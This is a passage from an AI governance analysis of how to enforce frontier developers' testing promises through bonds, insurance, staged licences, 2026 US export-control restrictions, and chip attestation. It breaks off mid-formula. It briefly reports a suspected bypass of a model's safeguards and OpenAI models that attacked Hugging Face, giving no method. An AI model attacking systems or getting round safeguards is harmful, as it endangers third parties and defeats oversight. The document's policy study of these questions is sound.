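Reputation helps least when breaches are hard to prove. It would help more if customers left on suspicion alone, because the developer would lose R even if nobody proved the breach. In that case, the bond would only have to exceed (G − R)/p, which is $10 billion when p is 0.1.

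The chance of proving a breach, p, is very different for the two halves of the invented promise. Suppose that $1 billion of the gain comes from early release, with a 90% chance of proof, and $500 million comes from secret research use, with a 10% chance. A bond of just over $1.1 billion would deter early release, but deterring the research use would take more than $5 billion, even though it is worth half as much to the developer. With a single bond of $2.5 billion, the developer would delay the release but still use the model secretly for research. Raising the chance of proving research use from 10% to 30% would reduce the necessary bond from $5 billion to about $1.7 billion, so money spent on detection could save far more in collateral.

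A bond can also be too large. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, models pledges by companies that sell AI-produced work. The pledge must be at least v/θ, where v is the value at stake for the client and θ is the chance of proving a failure. It also can't exceed either the capital a claimant could reach or mv, where m is the multiple of the client's stake that courts will enforce. In Bauer's model, the chance of proof depends partly on how much the checker relies on the same AI model that produced the work. This dependence could also be a problem for an evaluator that used the developer's own models to look for breaches.

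A compute provider may lose almost nothing from a breach, so for a provider, Bauer's legal limit is as serious an obstacle to a bond as it is to damages fixed in advance. Even if a court allowed a bond of twice the provider's stake, the provider would have to show a stake of $1.25 billion to justify a $2.5 billion bond. A legislature could avoid the problem by writing the bond into a statute, as the US Congress did for coal mines.

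### Mines and nuclear plants

In *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management* (1990), Costanza and Perrings proposed bonds for projects with uncertain environmental effects. A company would deposit an amount equal to the best current estimate of the largest damage it might cause. It would get the money back, with part of the interest, if it could show that the damage had not happened and would not happen. The burden of proof would therefore fall on the company rather than the public.

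Perrings's *Environmental Bonds and the Incentive to Research* considers activities with no precedent. With no past cases from which to estimate the probability of harm, the only information comes from research done beforehand. A new frontier model's most worrying abilities may also have no precedent, although the model itself has some. If a developer could recover its deposit only after good test results, it would have a reason to pay for thorough tests, but also a reason to prefer easy ones.

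Coal mining has the longest record of forfeitable bonds with figures. Before digging, an American operator must post a bond large enough to pay for restoring the land if it abandons the site. Regulators held about $10.2 billion of these bonds in 2017, according to GAO, three-quarters of it in surety bonds. Operators forfeited more than 450 bonds between July 2007 and June 2016. The money covered the cost of restoration in about 52% of cases and fell short in about 22%. In the rest, officials did not yet know whether it would be enough.

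Officials said the shortfalls arose because some operators had departed from the mining plan the regulator had used to set the bond, and others had caused water pollution that nobody had allowed for. An AI developer's bond could similarly prove too small if the developer trained a more valuable model than it had described.

A request to increase a bond may also come too late. The operator of a Utah mine with a $445,000 bond stopped mining in 2012 and filed for bankruptcy in 2013. The state reviewed the mine in 2014 and asked for another $195,000, which the operator never paid. A developer in the middle of a training run would be easier to press for a larger bond, because it still needs its chips.

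The worst results came from self-bonding, in which some states let coal companies guarantee clean-up work on the strength of their own finances. A company could qualify with a net worth of $10 million, as long as its self-bonds did not exceed a quarter of its tangible net worth in the United States. Three of the largest coal companies filed for bankruptcy in 2015 and 2016. *Self-Bonding in an Era of Coal Bankruptcy* put all outstanding self-bonds at $3.86 billion, of which companies then in bankruptcy owed $2.4 billion, or 62%. Wyoming Public Media (2018) reported that taxpayers nearly had to pay for the clean-up. GAO suggested that Congress consider abolishing self-bonds, which it had not found in any of the other mining and energy industries it reviewed.

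A self-bond may give a regulator little protection, even if the AI developer behind it is worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Much of that value may rest on expected profits from future models, and it could disappear just when the developer is under the most pressure to break its promise.

The American nuclear industry shows that companies can set aside large sums for a long time. Before a plant starts operating, its owner must arrange a trust fund, a guarantee from its parent company or something similar to pay for dismantling the plant, as the inspector general of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC OIG) explains. At the end of 2024, the funds for 94 operating reactors held about $84 billion, according to NRC's *Summary of Staff Biennial Review and Findings* (2026), which found no shortfalls. That is about $0.9 billion per reactor, so a $2.5 billion bond would roughly equal the savings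 for three reactors. Owners report on the funds every two years and must correct any shortfall by the next report.

The good result was partly luck. The investment consultancy Callan (2025) found that the funds it surveyed grew from 82.5% of estimated decommissioning costs in 2022 to almost 100% in 2024, largely because share prices rose. A bond invested in technology shares might lose value just as the developer got into trouble. Misuse of the funds has been minor. Nuclear News' *NRC could improve decommissioning trust fund oversight, OIG reports* (2025) describes four violations in 2023 and 2024, in which owners spent a total of $266,000 on other work.

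This evidence is more about collecting money than about deterrence. Nuclear funds are savings for work that everyone knows is coming. GAO's count of the bonds that coal operators lost leaves out the mines that operators restored only to get their money back, which nobody can count. Boyd reviewed American rules of this kind and concluded that they significantly improve deterrence, enforcement and cost recovery, though they need reform.

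### Bonds and insurance proposed for AI

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would use private money to promote AI safety. Most of those described here deal with paying for harm, and none would have a developer deposit money before training and lose it for skipping a promised test.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives the most detailed insurance proposal. Trout works for an AI insurance start-up, which did not fund the research. Under the proposal, the few developers at the frontier would have to carry at least about $2 billion of insurance against specified catastrophes, such as attacks with biological weapons or failures of critical infrastructure. The insurer would need a high financial rating. It could not be a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because the largest companies would then insure themselves. A captive would have much the same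 weakness as a self-bond.

Insurers told Trout that they might cover a few hundred million dollars at a yearly price of 6–10% of the limit. The market would probably fail for cover much above $500 million. Trout would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threaten to make existing insurers provide the cover jointly if the developers didn't form one. At 6–10%, $2 billion of cover would cost $120–200 million a year, and the top of that range equals the bond in the example.

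An insurer could inspect the developer and make 90 days of outside testing a condition of insurance. If the law also required developers to have insurance before releasing a model, the insurer could delay a release without going to court. But the insurer could also waive the condition, and it would have little reason to enforce a promise it thought irrelevant to its own losses.

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers would make AI much safer. They point to insurance against cyberattacks, where insurers lacked data, relied on questionnaires and set most premiums by a customer's revenue or industry. Customers who improved their security often paid no less. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to help AI companies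 avoid lawsuits more than accidents. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that some insurers seem ready to exclude some or all uses of AI when they renew policies.

Trout replies that insurers can require particular precautions even when they can't price a risk precisely, and that crude prices based on a company's size still discourage the company from doing too much too fast. That may be right about overall risk, but it doesn't help much with the invented promise, because a premium based on size is the same whether the developer waits 90 days or 20.

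AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) instead proposes raising money from investors through catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. The developer pays the investors yearly interest, and they lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster happens. The proposal assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and adds four to six times that amount to attract investors, so the developer would pay 10–14% a year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would raise roughly $350–500 million. Safer developers would pay less, and regulators could make the bonds a condition of a licence.

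Despite its name, this is not a forfeitable bond, because the investors, not the developer, lose the money. The developer's only incentive is the interest rate. If an early release doubled its yearly payment, the developer would pay another $10 million, less than 1% of what it gained from the release.

Other proposals contain useful pieces. *Resourced Authority* (2026) models a system in which a company running AI agents posts a bond and loses it for verified harm. Companies have a reason to join because their liability is limited to the bond while they stay within their authorised limits, though it is uncapped outside them. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that AI agents themselves could deposit computing time and forfeit it for violating a contract, but leaves the detailed rules to later work. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic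 Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill that would make frontier developers pay for catastrophic harm without proof of fault. The summary includes no bond or compulsory insurance, so victims could win a case against a company with no money left.

### Who decides, and who gets the money?

Somebody has to decide whether the developer broke its promise. A developer that could lose $2.5 billion would be willing to pay a great deal for a favourable ruling, so a larger bond also gives it more reason to influence the judge. The outside evaluator is a poor choice of judge if it hopes the developer will hire it again.

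An honest judge will still make mistakes. If f is the chance that a developer loses its bond after keeping its promise, a breach raises the risk of forfeiture only from f to p, and the condition becomes (p − f)B > G. With f at 2%, the bond in the example has to rise to about $2.6 billion, and a developer that keeps its promise has an expected loss of about $52 million.

One remedy is an independent arbiter whom neither side can choose or dismiss alone. Another is to make the bond payable on an event that a bank could check from documents, such as the model going on sale before the evaluator has signed a report. This wouldn't work for disputes over what counts as research, which require judgement. AI Frontiers describes a compromise for catastrophe bonds, in which a measurable event moves the money into escrow and a court later decides who gets it. For the invented promise, a release on day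 20 could freeze the bond at once, and the arbiter could then rule on any excuses.

The beneficiary may also be tempted to invent a breach so that it can collect the bond. A provider that collected $2.5 billion would receive as much as SpaceX charges Anthropic for two months of Colossus 1, without supplying any chips. In *Resourced Authority*, the system destroys the forfeited money, so nobody profits from a forfeiture. The parties could also send the money to a public fund. But a beneficiary that gains nothing from a forfeiture might overlook a breach in return for a private payment smaller than the bond, which would leave both sides better off. Letting a regulator claim the bond as well would make such a deal harder.

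Partial forfeits would make mistakes less costly, and an arbiter might be readier to impose a moderate penalty than a ruinous one. If each missing day is again worth about $17 million to the developer and p is 0.6, the forfeit would have to be about $28 million per missing day to deter an early release. The developer would lose $1.9 billion of the bond if it released the model on day 20, but only $28 million if it did so on day 89. The scheme fails if most of the gain comes from beating a rival by a few days, because those days would then be worth far more than $28 million each.

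### Gains and harms too large for a bond

No bond could pay for the worst outcomes. A proposal published by Lawfare cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, which is 6,400 times the bond in the example. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* notes that once the damages would bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to avoid further harm. A bond tied to a promise partly avoids this problem. The developer loses it for skipping the tests, even if nothing goes wrong afterwards, so the bond has to exceed the developer's gain from skipping them rather than the public's loss.

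Breaches are harder to deter when the developer expects to gain a great deal from them. Suppose the developer believes that a three-month lead will decide who dominates the industry, and values that lead at $100 billion. With p at 0.6, the bond would have to exceed $167 billion, and locking it up for a year would cost over $13 billion, several times the cost of the training run. Perhaps no bond would be large enough if the developer's leaders believe that a careless rival will cause a disaster unless they beat that rival.

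Bonds also favour rich companies. A small developer that had to borrow $2.5 billion at 15% would pay $375 million a year, while a rival with spare cash would give up $200 million. The bond could be smaller for a smaller training run if there was also less to gain from a breach, and Trout suggests scaling compulsory insurance in a similar way. Six American coal states use bond pools instead. Operators can generally post less than the full cost of restoring their land, but they also pay fees into a shared fund that covers the sites others abandon. A pool of AI developers would make bonds cheaper, but each member would pay for only part of its own breach. The Lawfare proposal would make frontier companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them couldn't pay for, and it treats shared costs as an advantage because they give companies a reason to watch one another. Rival developers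 may well be better than a regulator at spotting secret research use, but they would also gain from accusing a competitor falsely.

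## Could a regulator grant permission in stages?

Under a staged licence, a regulator grants permission to train a model and later permission to use or release it, with conditions on each step. The regulator can then enforce a testing promise without holding any of the developer's money, if the law forbids the developer to move to the next step until it has kept the promise.

In the invented example, the regulator would let the training run start only after the developer had filed a plan for 90 days of outside testing. The developer could not lawfully sell the model or use it for research until the regulator had seen the evaluator's report and granted the next permission. Under SB 53, the model can stay on sale until California notices a breach and wins a lawsuit. A staged licence keeps the model off the market until the regulator acts, so delay hurts the developer. The developer also can't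 cancel the condition on its own.

On day 20 the developer still has the weights, so it could release the model early without a licence and earn an extra $1.5 billion. But an unlicensed release is easy to prove, because a court only has to check whether the regulator gave permission. The developer will also want a licence for its next training run. If a breach would disqualify it from getting that licence, and it expects the next model to earn $3 billion after costs, it stands to lose twice what it would gain by releasing early.

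The scheme then depends on whether the regulator will really refuse permission for a finished model. Suppose the regulator compares a model's benefit to society, W, with the harm it expects, H, and the cost of training, C. Before training, it should refuse if

H > W − C.

After training, the developer has spent C whatever the regulator decides, so the regulator should refuse only if

H > W.

Suppose a model would be worth $5 billion if released and would cost $2 billion to train. A regulator that expected $4 billion of harm from the release would forbid the training run. But if the model had already been trained, the regulator would allow the release, because the $2 billion would already be spent. It would be reasoning correctly both times, like a government that doesn't want houses on a flood plain but builds dams to protect them once they are there. A developer that foresees this has a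 reason to get the model built before anyone looks closely at the risks.

### Nuclear plants and sunk costs

American utilities used to need two permissions for a nuclear plant, a construction permit to build it and an operating licence to run it. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission let a company start building the Fermi reactor near Detroit, although the commission's own advisers doubted they had enough information to call it safe. Labour unions sued. In 1961 the Supreme Court upheld the permit by seven votes to two, partly because the company was building at its own risk and might never get to operate the plant. Justice William Douglas dissented, arguing that the commission would find it harder to refuse a licence after the company had invested millions. "No agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant,'" he wrote. The reactor got its operating licence, and part of its core melted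 in 1966.

The later record mostly supports Douglas. In January 1984 a licensing board of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Atomic Energy Commission's successor, refused an operating licence for the Byron plant in Illinois, a $3 billion-plus project, because it had doubts about quality control. An appeal board sent the case back, and the first reactor had a licence before the end of the year. At Shoreham on Long Island, local officials refused to take part in evacuation planning because they thought nobody could evacuate the area safely. The NRC still licensed the plant for full power in 1989, after its owner had spent more than $5 billion. New York State kept it closed by making a deal with the owner.

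The NRC could still be tough without formally refusing a licence. In 1982 it stopped safety-related work at the Zimmer plant in Ohio because of poor construction. The owners gave up on nuclear power there in 1984, when the plant was about 97% complete, and converted it to burn coal.

In 1989 the NRC introduced a combined licence, which covers both construction and operation. The utility and the NRC agree in advance on the inspections and tests that the finished plant must pass. Before the utility loads any fuel, the NRC has to find that the plant meets the agreed criteria. Opponents can get a hearing at that point only if they show that the plant probably doesn't meet them, so they can't reopen the question of whether it should have been built.

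The NRC issued the first combined licences in February 2012, for two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia. In August 2022, a few days after the utility reported that it had finished the first reactor, the NRC found that the reactor met all of its roughly 400 criteria. The two reactors cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. With so much already spent, the NRC could resist pressure better by applying criteria agreed ten years earlier than by making a fresh judgement about safety.

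A combined licence also moves the hardest decision to before construction, when the applicant has less to lose from a refusal. In January 2022 the NRC rejected an application from the start-up Oklo, partly because it lacked information about possible accidents. Oklo had not started building, so it lost little beyond time and paperwork.

An AI regulator would find it harder to copy the agreed criteria. Engineers settle most of a reactor's design before construction, but a developer may learn what its model can do only after training it. The regulator could fix in advance how long the tests last, who runs them and which dangers they cover, but it would have to leave some room for unforeseen dangers. The more room it leaves, the more it has to rely on its own judgement after the developer has already paid for training.

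### Drugs sold before the evidence is complete

Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has used accelerated approval to let companies sell some drugs for serious diseases on early evidence, such as a shrinking tumour, that a drug will probably help patients. In return, the company promises to run a further trial to confirm the benefit. Once the drug is on sale, the company has little reason to hurry the trial, because it costs money and a bad result could end the drug's sales.

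Many companies were late with their trials. The inspector general of the US health department reported in 2022 that the FDA had granted 278 accelerated approvals by the end of 2021, and that 104 of them still had unfinished trials. For 35 of those 104, at least one trial had passed its planned completion date, in one case by nearly 12 years. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion between 2018 and 2021 on drugs with overdue trials.

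The FDA was also slow to act on bad results. It approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. The confirmatory trial found no benefit, and in 2020 the agency's drug centre proposed to withdraw approval. The manufacturer contested this, and the FDA did not withdraw approval until April 2023. Patients and doctors had come to rely on the drug, which gave the manufacturer allies it would not have had before approval.

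In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approves a drug. Congress also required companies to report on their progress every 180 days and gave the agency a quicker procedure for withdrawing approval. In March 2024 the FDA declined to approve odronextamab, a lymphoma drug made by Regeneron. The company said the only obstacle was its progress in enrolling patients for the confirmatory trials. The FDA could press Regeneron on enrollment because it had not yet granted the approval the company wanted.

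A developer that has promised 90 days of testing is like a drug company that has promised a trial. The 2022 reform suggests the regulator should not accept a promise to hire an evaluator later. It could refuse permission to train until the developer had signed a contract with an evaluator and agreed on the evaluator's access.

### From SB 1047 to a release gate

In 2024, California nearly adopted a law with stages, SB 1047, which would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. The bill required a developer, before training such a model, to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely and write a safety protocol describing its tests. The developer then had to assess whether the model could help cause disasters such as mass casualties. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not release the model or use it internally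 for anything beyond training and testing.

SB 1047 would also have required companies that operate large computing clusters to identify any customer that bought enough computing power for a training run of this size, ask whether the customer planned one, and be able to shut down the machines the customer was using.

The bill did not require a licence, because the developer judged the risk itself and needed nobody's approval. The attorney general could ask a court to stop a dangerous release. The largest fines applied only when a violation had caused harm or imminently threatened public safety. For a first violation, they were capped at 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, which would be at most $200 million in the invented example. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which has no such ban on release.

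*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how existing duties could grow into a full licensing system in four phases.

1. Developers already had to notify the government of very large training runs in some places. They could later have to submit a risk assessment, including a plan for testing, and eventually get approval before they start. Regulators already approve rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments in this way.
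2. Rules on security would become stricter. On RAND's five-level scale, no company had reached level three in 2024.
3. Data centres would report how customers use their chips, and auditors would look for runs that nobody had declared.
4. Regulators would decide whether to authorise a model's release on the basis of independent tests.

Belfield would enforce this oversight by controlling access to chips, so a developer that refused it could not get enough for a frontier training run. This threat, like a compute provider's leverage, would be weaker once training was over.

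A Lawfare article divides the process slightly differently, with possible licences for assembling the hardware, training the model and deploying it. The recent proposals mostly agree that outsiders should check what developers do. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain both development and deployment in ways that others can verify and independently audit.

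The heads of leading developers have also moved towards supporting a check before release. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei argued that rules for AI should resemble those for aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if it judged the risks unacceptable based on the tests.

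OpenAI's blueprint would give the government less control over a model's release. It would require an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, before release. But as the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out, CAISI could not block the model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed a deadline.

| Proposal | Before training | Before internal use | Before release |
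|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developer writes a safety protocol | Developer judges the risk | Developer judges the risk; a court can intervene |
| Belfield | Risk assessment, later perhaps approval | No separate permission | Regulator decides |
| Amodei | No permission needed | No permission needed | Outside tests; government can block |
| OpenAI's blueprint | No permission needed | No permission needed | Government tests but can't block |

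### The restrictions of summer 2026

The US government has already stopped the release of frontier models, even without a licensing law. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking agencies to set up a framework under which AI developers could voluntarily give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release (Fortune, 2026). The order expressly did not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

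Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, wherever they were, access to its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at that scale, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the concern. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but replied that the method exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

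Commerce used its export control authority to send an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department often sends such letters about shipments of chip-making equipment to China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

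Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt that the order was lawful. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country. Export rules also cover the "release" of technology to a foreigner, but a Fable user never sees the weights or the code. The government could argue that people can use a model's replies to train a copy, but the rules don't treat giving a foreigner a compiled program in the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it. A company sued over the order on June 23.

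The Commerce Department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on June 26 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). It lifted the remaining controls on June 30. According to DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and address them.

OpenAI went through a milder version. On June 26, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, the administration was to approve customers case by case, and its criteria were unclear. OpenAI wrote that it didn't believe this kind of process should become "the long-term default". On July 8, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026)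 reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. A White House official denied that OpenAI had needed clearance, saying "No such permission is required or granted".

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, supported that reading in July. When asked in Congress how the government could get the next developer to come forward, he said companies now knew that the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't (S&P Global, 2026).

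These events are evidence that a government would be willing to stop a valuable finished model. Commerce withdrew two models that were already on sale. It needed no lawsuit and did not consult the State, Defense and Energy departments, which normally review export licences. However, restoring access took only 18 days, and the models were never permanently barred from sale.

The restrictions came with no published conditions, so a relying party such as a compute provider could not have found out in May what Fable 5 had to do to stay on the market. A developer can't promise to meet a test it hasn't seen, and nobody can tell afterwards whether the government applied an unpublished test fairly. In early August the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework but kept it secret. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes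 the whole period as one of restricting and releasing models "with few rules or transparency".

### Bills in Congress

Congress could replace this discretion with a statute. Stan reported that the draft senators were negotiating in September would let the government block unsafe models. Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by September 29 and that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the November elections.

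Several senators tried other routes. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). John Kennedy, a Republican, asked the Senate to pass the AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single objection can block. That attempt failed in mid-September (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). At the end of the month, a Republican objection also blocked a safety bill from Mark Warner, a Democrat, who promised to keep trying (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026). These objections prevented quick passage but did not defeat the bills.

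The FRONTIER Act, a more detailed proposal, would require transparency reports, independent audits and incident reports, give the government an emergency power, and override some state laws. The Foundation for American Innovation praises the bill for leaving technical standards to outside experts, because standards written into a statute would soon be out of date. That is sensible, but it means that a developer planning a training run could not learn from the statute alone which standards its model would have to meet.

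The states have gone further in some respects. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that California will certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors. Florida is trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards, which would amount to a condition on training.

Even a federal licensing law might not survive in court. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) argue that restricting a model's release would be a prior restraint, meaning that the government stops speech before it happens. American courts are very suspicious of prior restraints. Mark and Scher also think the First Amendment probably does not protect the weights themselves, which would help a regulator that controlled who may hold them.

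### How developers could get round a licence

A licence required only for release would not cover internal deployment. One of the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 was a research prototype that the company said it had never intended to release, so a release licence would not have applied to it. In the invented example, the developer could skip the testing period while using the model for research, and ask for permission to release it only when it was ready to sell.

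To cover this gap, a regulator needs a separate permission for internal use and some way to see that use. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposes quarterly confidential reports on how far developers have automated their own research, with important changes reported within four business days. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) goes further, proposing independent examiners inside companies, as the government has at nuclear plants and large banks. An on-site examiner would have a fair chance of noticing forbidden research on day 30, while a quarterly report might not reach the regulator until the 90 days were over.

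Compute thresholds leave another gap, because developers need less computing power each year to reach the same ability. Governments use these thresholds because they can measure a planned run before they can measure what the model will do. If efficiency triples every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ in a year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two. Newsom made a related objection when he vetoed SB 1047, saying that smaller models may be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. Belfield expects the threshold to rise over time so that it affects only a few developers. That would keep the burden small, but models with last year's dangerous abilities would fall below the threshold. Belfield also accepts that the whole approach would be less attractive if better algorithms or training spread over many sites weakened the link between large data centres and capable models.

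The tests may be too weak to justify a refusal. According to Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others spent thousands of hours before Fable 5's launch looking for ways around its safeguards, and none of them found one that worked broadly. Within days of the launch, the US government still decided that the model was too risky. Either the tests missed something important or the government overreacted, and there isn't enough public evidence to tell which.

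Testing also takes staff. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers. If each released four models a year and each model needed 90 days of tests, a regulator would have about five evaluations running at any time. If it fell behind, developers could release their models untested under OpenAI's blueprint. Under a strict licence, safe models would be delayed along with unsafe ones, and companies would press politicians to relax the rule.

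Regulators can also become too close to an industry. The Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote and regulate nuclear power until Congress split the two roles in 1974. An AI regulator would depend on a few companies for expertise and its staff's future jobs, and those companies could afford to comply with rules that would stop a smaller rival. Critics raise this concern about proposals from Amodei and OpenAI.

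Political favouritism is the opposite danger. The Center for American Progress notes that the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic when it restricted the company's models, and warns that a president could hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's. The Wall Street Journal reported that the chief executive of Amazon, which supplies Anthropic with chips, had raised concerns about the models with the White House before the letter. Kessler would not confirm or deny the report and said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". Third Way adds that political decisions might let more dangerous models onto the market. In response to such worries, War on the Rocks argues that the June episode is a reason to create an agency, because without one the outcome depends on companies' unchecked claims.

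A developer could try to escape the regulator by training abroad, but a frontier run is difficult to move because it needs an enormous data centre and chips that the United States controls. Belfield proposes making this harder with a Secure Chips Agreement, under which countries could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation. Moving a finished model is much easier. A developer could train at home under a licence and then have an affiliate release the model from another country, unless the licence also restricted where the weights could go.

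### Who holds the regulator to its terms?

A staged licence moves part of the credibility problem from the developer to the regulator. A developer will hesitate to spend $2 billion if the regulator might add conditions afterwards. The regulator might also drop its conditions, which will make a compute provider hesitate to rely on the licence.

The US government changed course quickly in 2026. In early June it announced that it was not creating a licensing system, then within two weeks it withdrew two models from the market. In September, after several incidents with AI agents, Trump promised that the administration would "not in any way hinder or stifle the Growth" of the industry. A provider could not have used any of these positions to predict the next.

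Amodei wants a statute to limit the power to block models to the four named risks and to protect companies from arbitrary decisions. The Center for American Progress would require the government to disclose any restriction and let courts review it, and would perhaps allow Congress to overrule it. These limits would mainly protect developers from a regulator that is too strict. In a later essay, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and criticises in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei adds some protection against a regulator that is too lenient. He argues that a federal law should set a minimum standard, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law should not shield a company from lawsuits.

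Nuclear law has rules for both tightening and loosening a licence. Under its backfit rule, the NRC generally can't impose a new requirement on a licensed plant unless the requirement would make the plant substantially safer and the benefit justifies the cost, though it can always require what is needed for adequate protection of the public. To loosen a licence, the plant's owner has to apply for an amendment. The NRC publishes notice of the application, and people with a stake in the outcome can ask for a hearing. A similar notice requirement for AI would at least warn a compute provider that the regulator was thinking of cutting the 90 days to ten. When Commerce lifted its controls on Fable 5, it set out Anthropic's commitments in a letter to the company, and the public learned of them because Reuters had seen the letter.

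## What can attestation prove about a training run?

A regulator that grants a licence on condition of 90 days of testing needs to know whether the tests took place, as does an arbiter deciding whether a developer forfeits its bond. The developer could let inspectors into its systems, but they might then see its weights, training data and plans. With attestation, the hardware produces a signed statement about which device ran which software, and an outsider can check the statement without seeing those secrets.

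### From a fingerprint to an attestation

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters called a fingerprint. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share one. Before training, a developer could make a hash commitment by writing down its testing plan, adding random characters so that nobody can guess the text, and publishing only the fingerprint. If the developer reveals the text a year later, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and compare it with the published one.

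A digital signature depends on a pair of numbers called the private key and the public key. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to calculate a signature from a file. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature was calculated from that file with the private key.

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected area of a chip. *Double Blind Evals* explains that the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which derives a private key from them. When an enclave starts, the chip also creates a temporary key and encrypts the enclave's memory, so the company that runs the data centre can't read it. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that running a language model in an enclave slows it by under 7% if it has 8 billion weights and by almost nothing if it has 70 billion.

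Remote attestation lets an outsider find out what an enclave is running before trusting it with any data:

1. As the enclave starts up, each layer of software hashes the next layer before handing over control.
2. The outsider sends a new random number, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a current one.
3. The chip signs a report that contains the fingerprints and the random number.
4. The outsider checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprints with those of the software it expects.

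| Tool | What it proves | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | The file has not changed since the developer published the fingerprint | That the file is true, or that the developer didn't commit to several versions and reveal the most convenient |
| Digital signature | Somebody with the private key signed this exact file | That the contents are true, or that nobody stole the key |
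| Enclave | The data centre's operator could not read the data, if the chip is sound | That the software inside doesn't leak the data |
| Remote attestation | A genuine chip loaded this exact software | That the software does what people want, and what other chips were doing |

A fingerprint also means little to an outsider who doesn't know which software it belongs to. Ideally, the source code is public and anyone can rebuild exactly the same program from it. Even then, everyone has to trust the chip manufacturer, which issues the certificates and keeps the chip's lowest layers of software secret.

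### Shavit's plan for logging a training run

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way for governments to check rules on large training runs. Such a run splits the model's weights across its chips, so each chip always holds an up-to-date piece. At random moments, the chip's built-in software would copy that piece and record its fingerprint. The timing has to be random because a dishonest developer could otherwise swap in false weights just before each snapshot.

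The developer would keep a transcript of the run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights. Inspectors would check a random sample of chips for signs of tampering and read the weight fingerprints stored on them. For each fingerprint, the developer would have to produce a transcript of training that results in the matching weights. Governments would also track chips from the factory onward so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

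Inspectors would not need to see every chip. Suppose a tenth of a company's chips took part in a forbidden run, and 95% of those hold a snapshot from it. A randomly chosen chip then reveals the run with probability q = 0.095, and a check of s chips reveals it with probability

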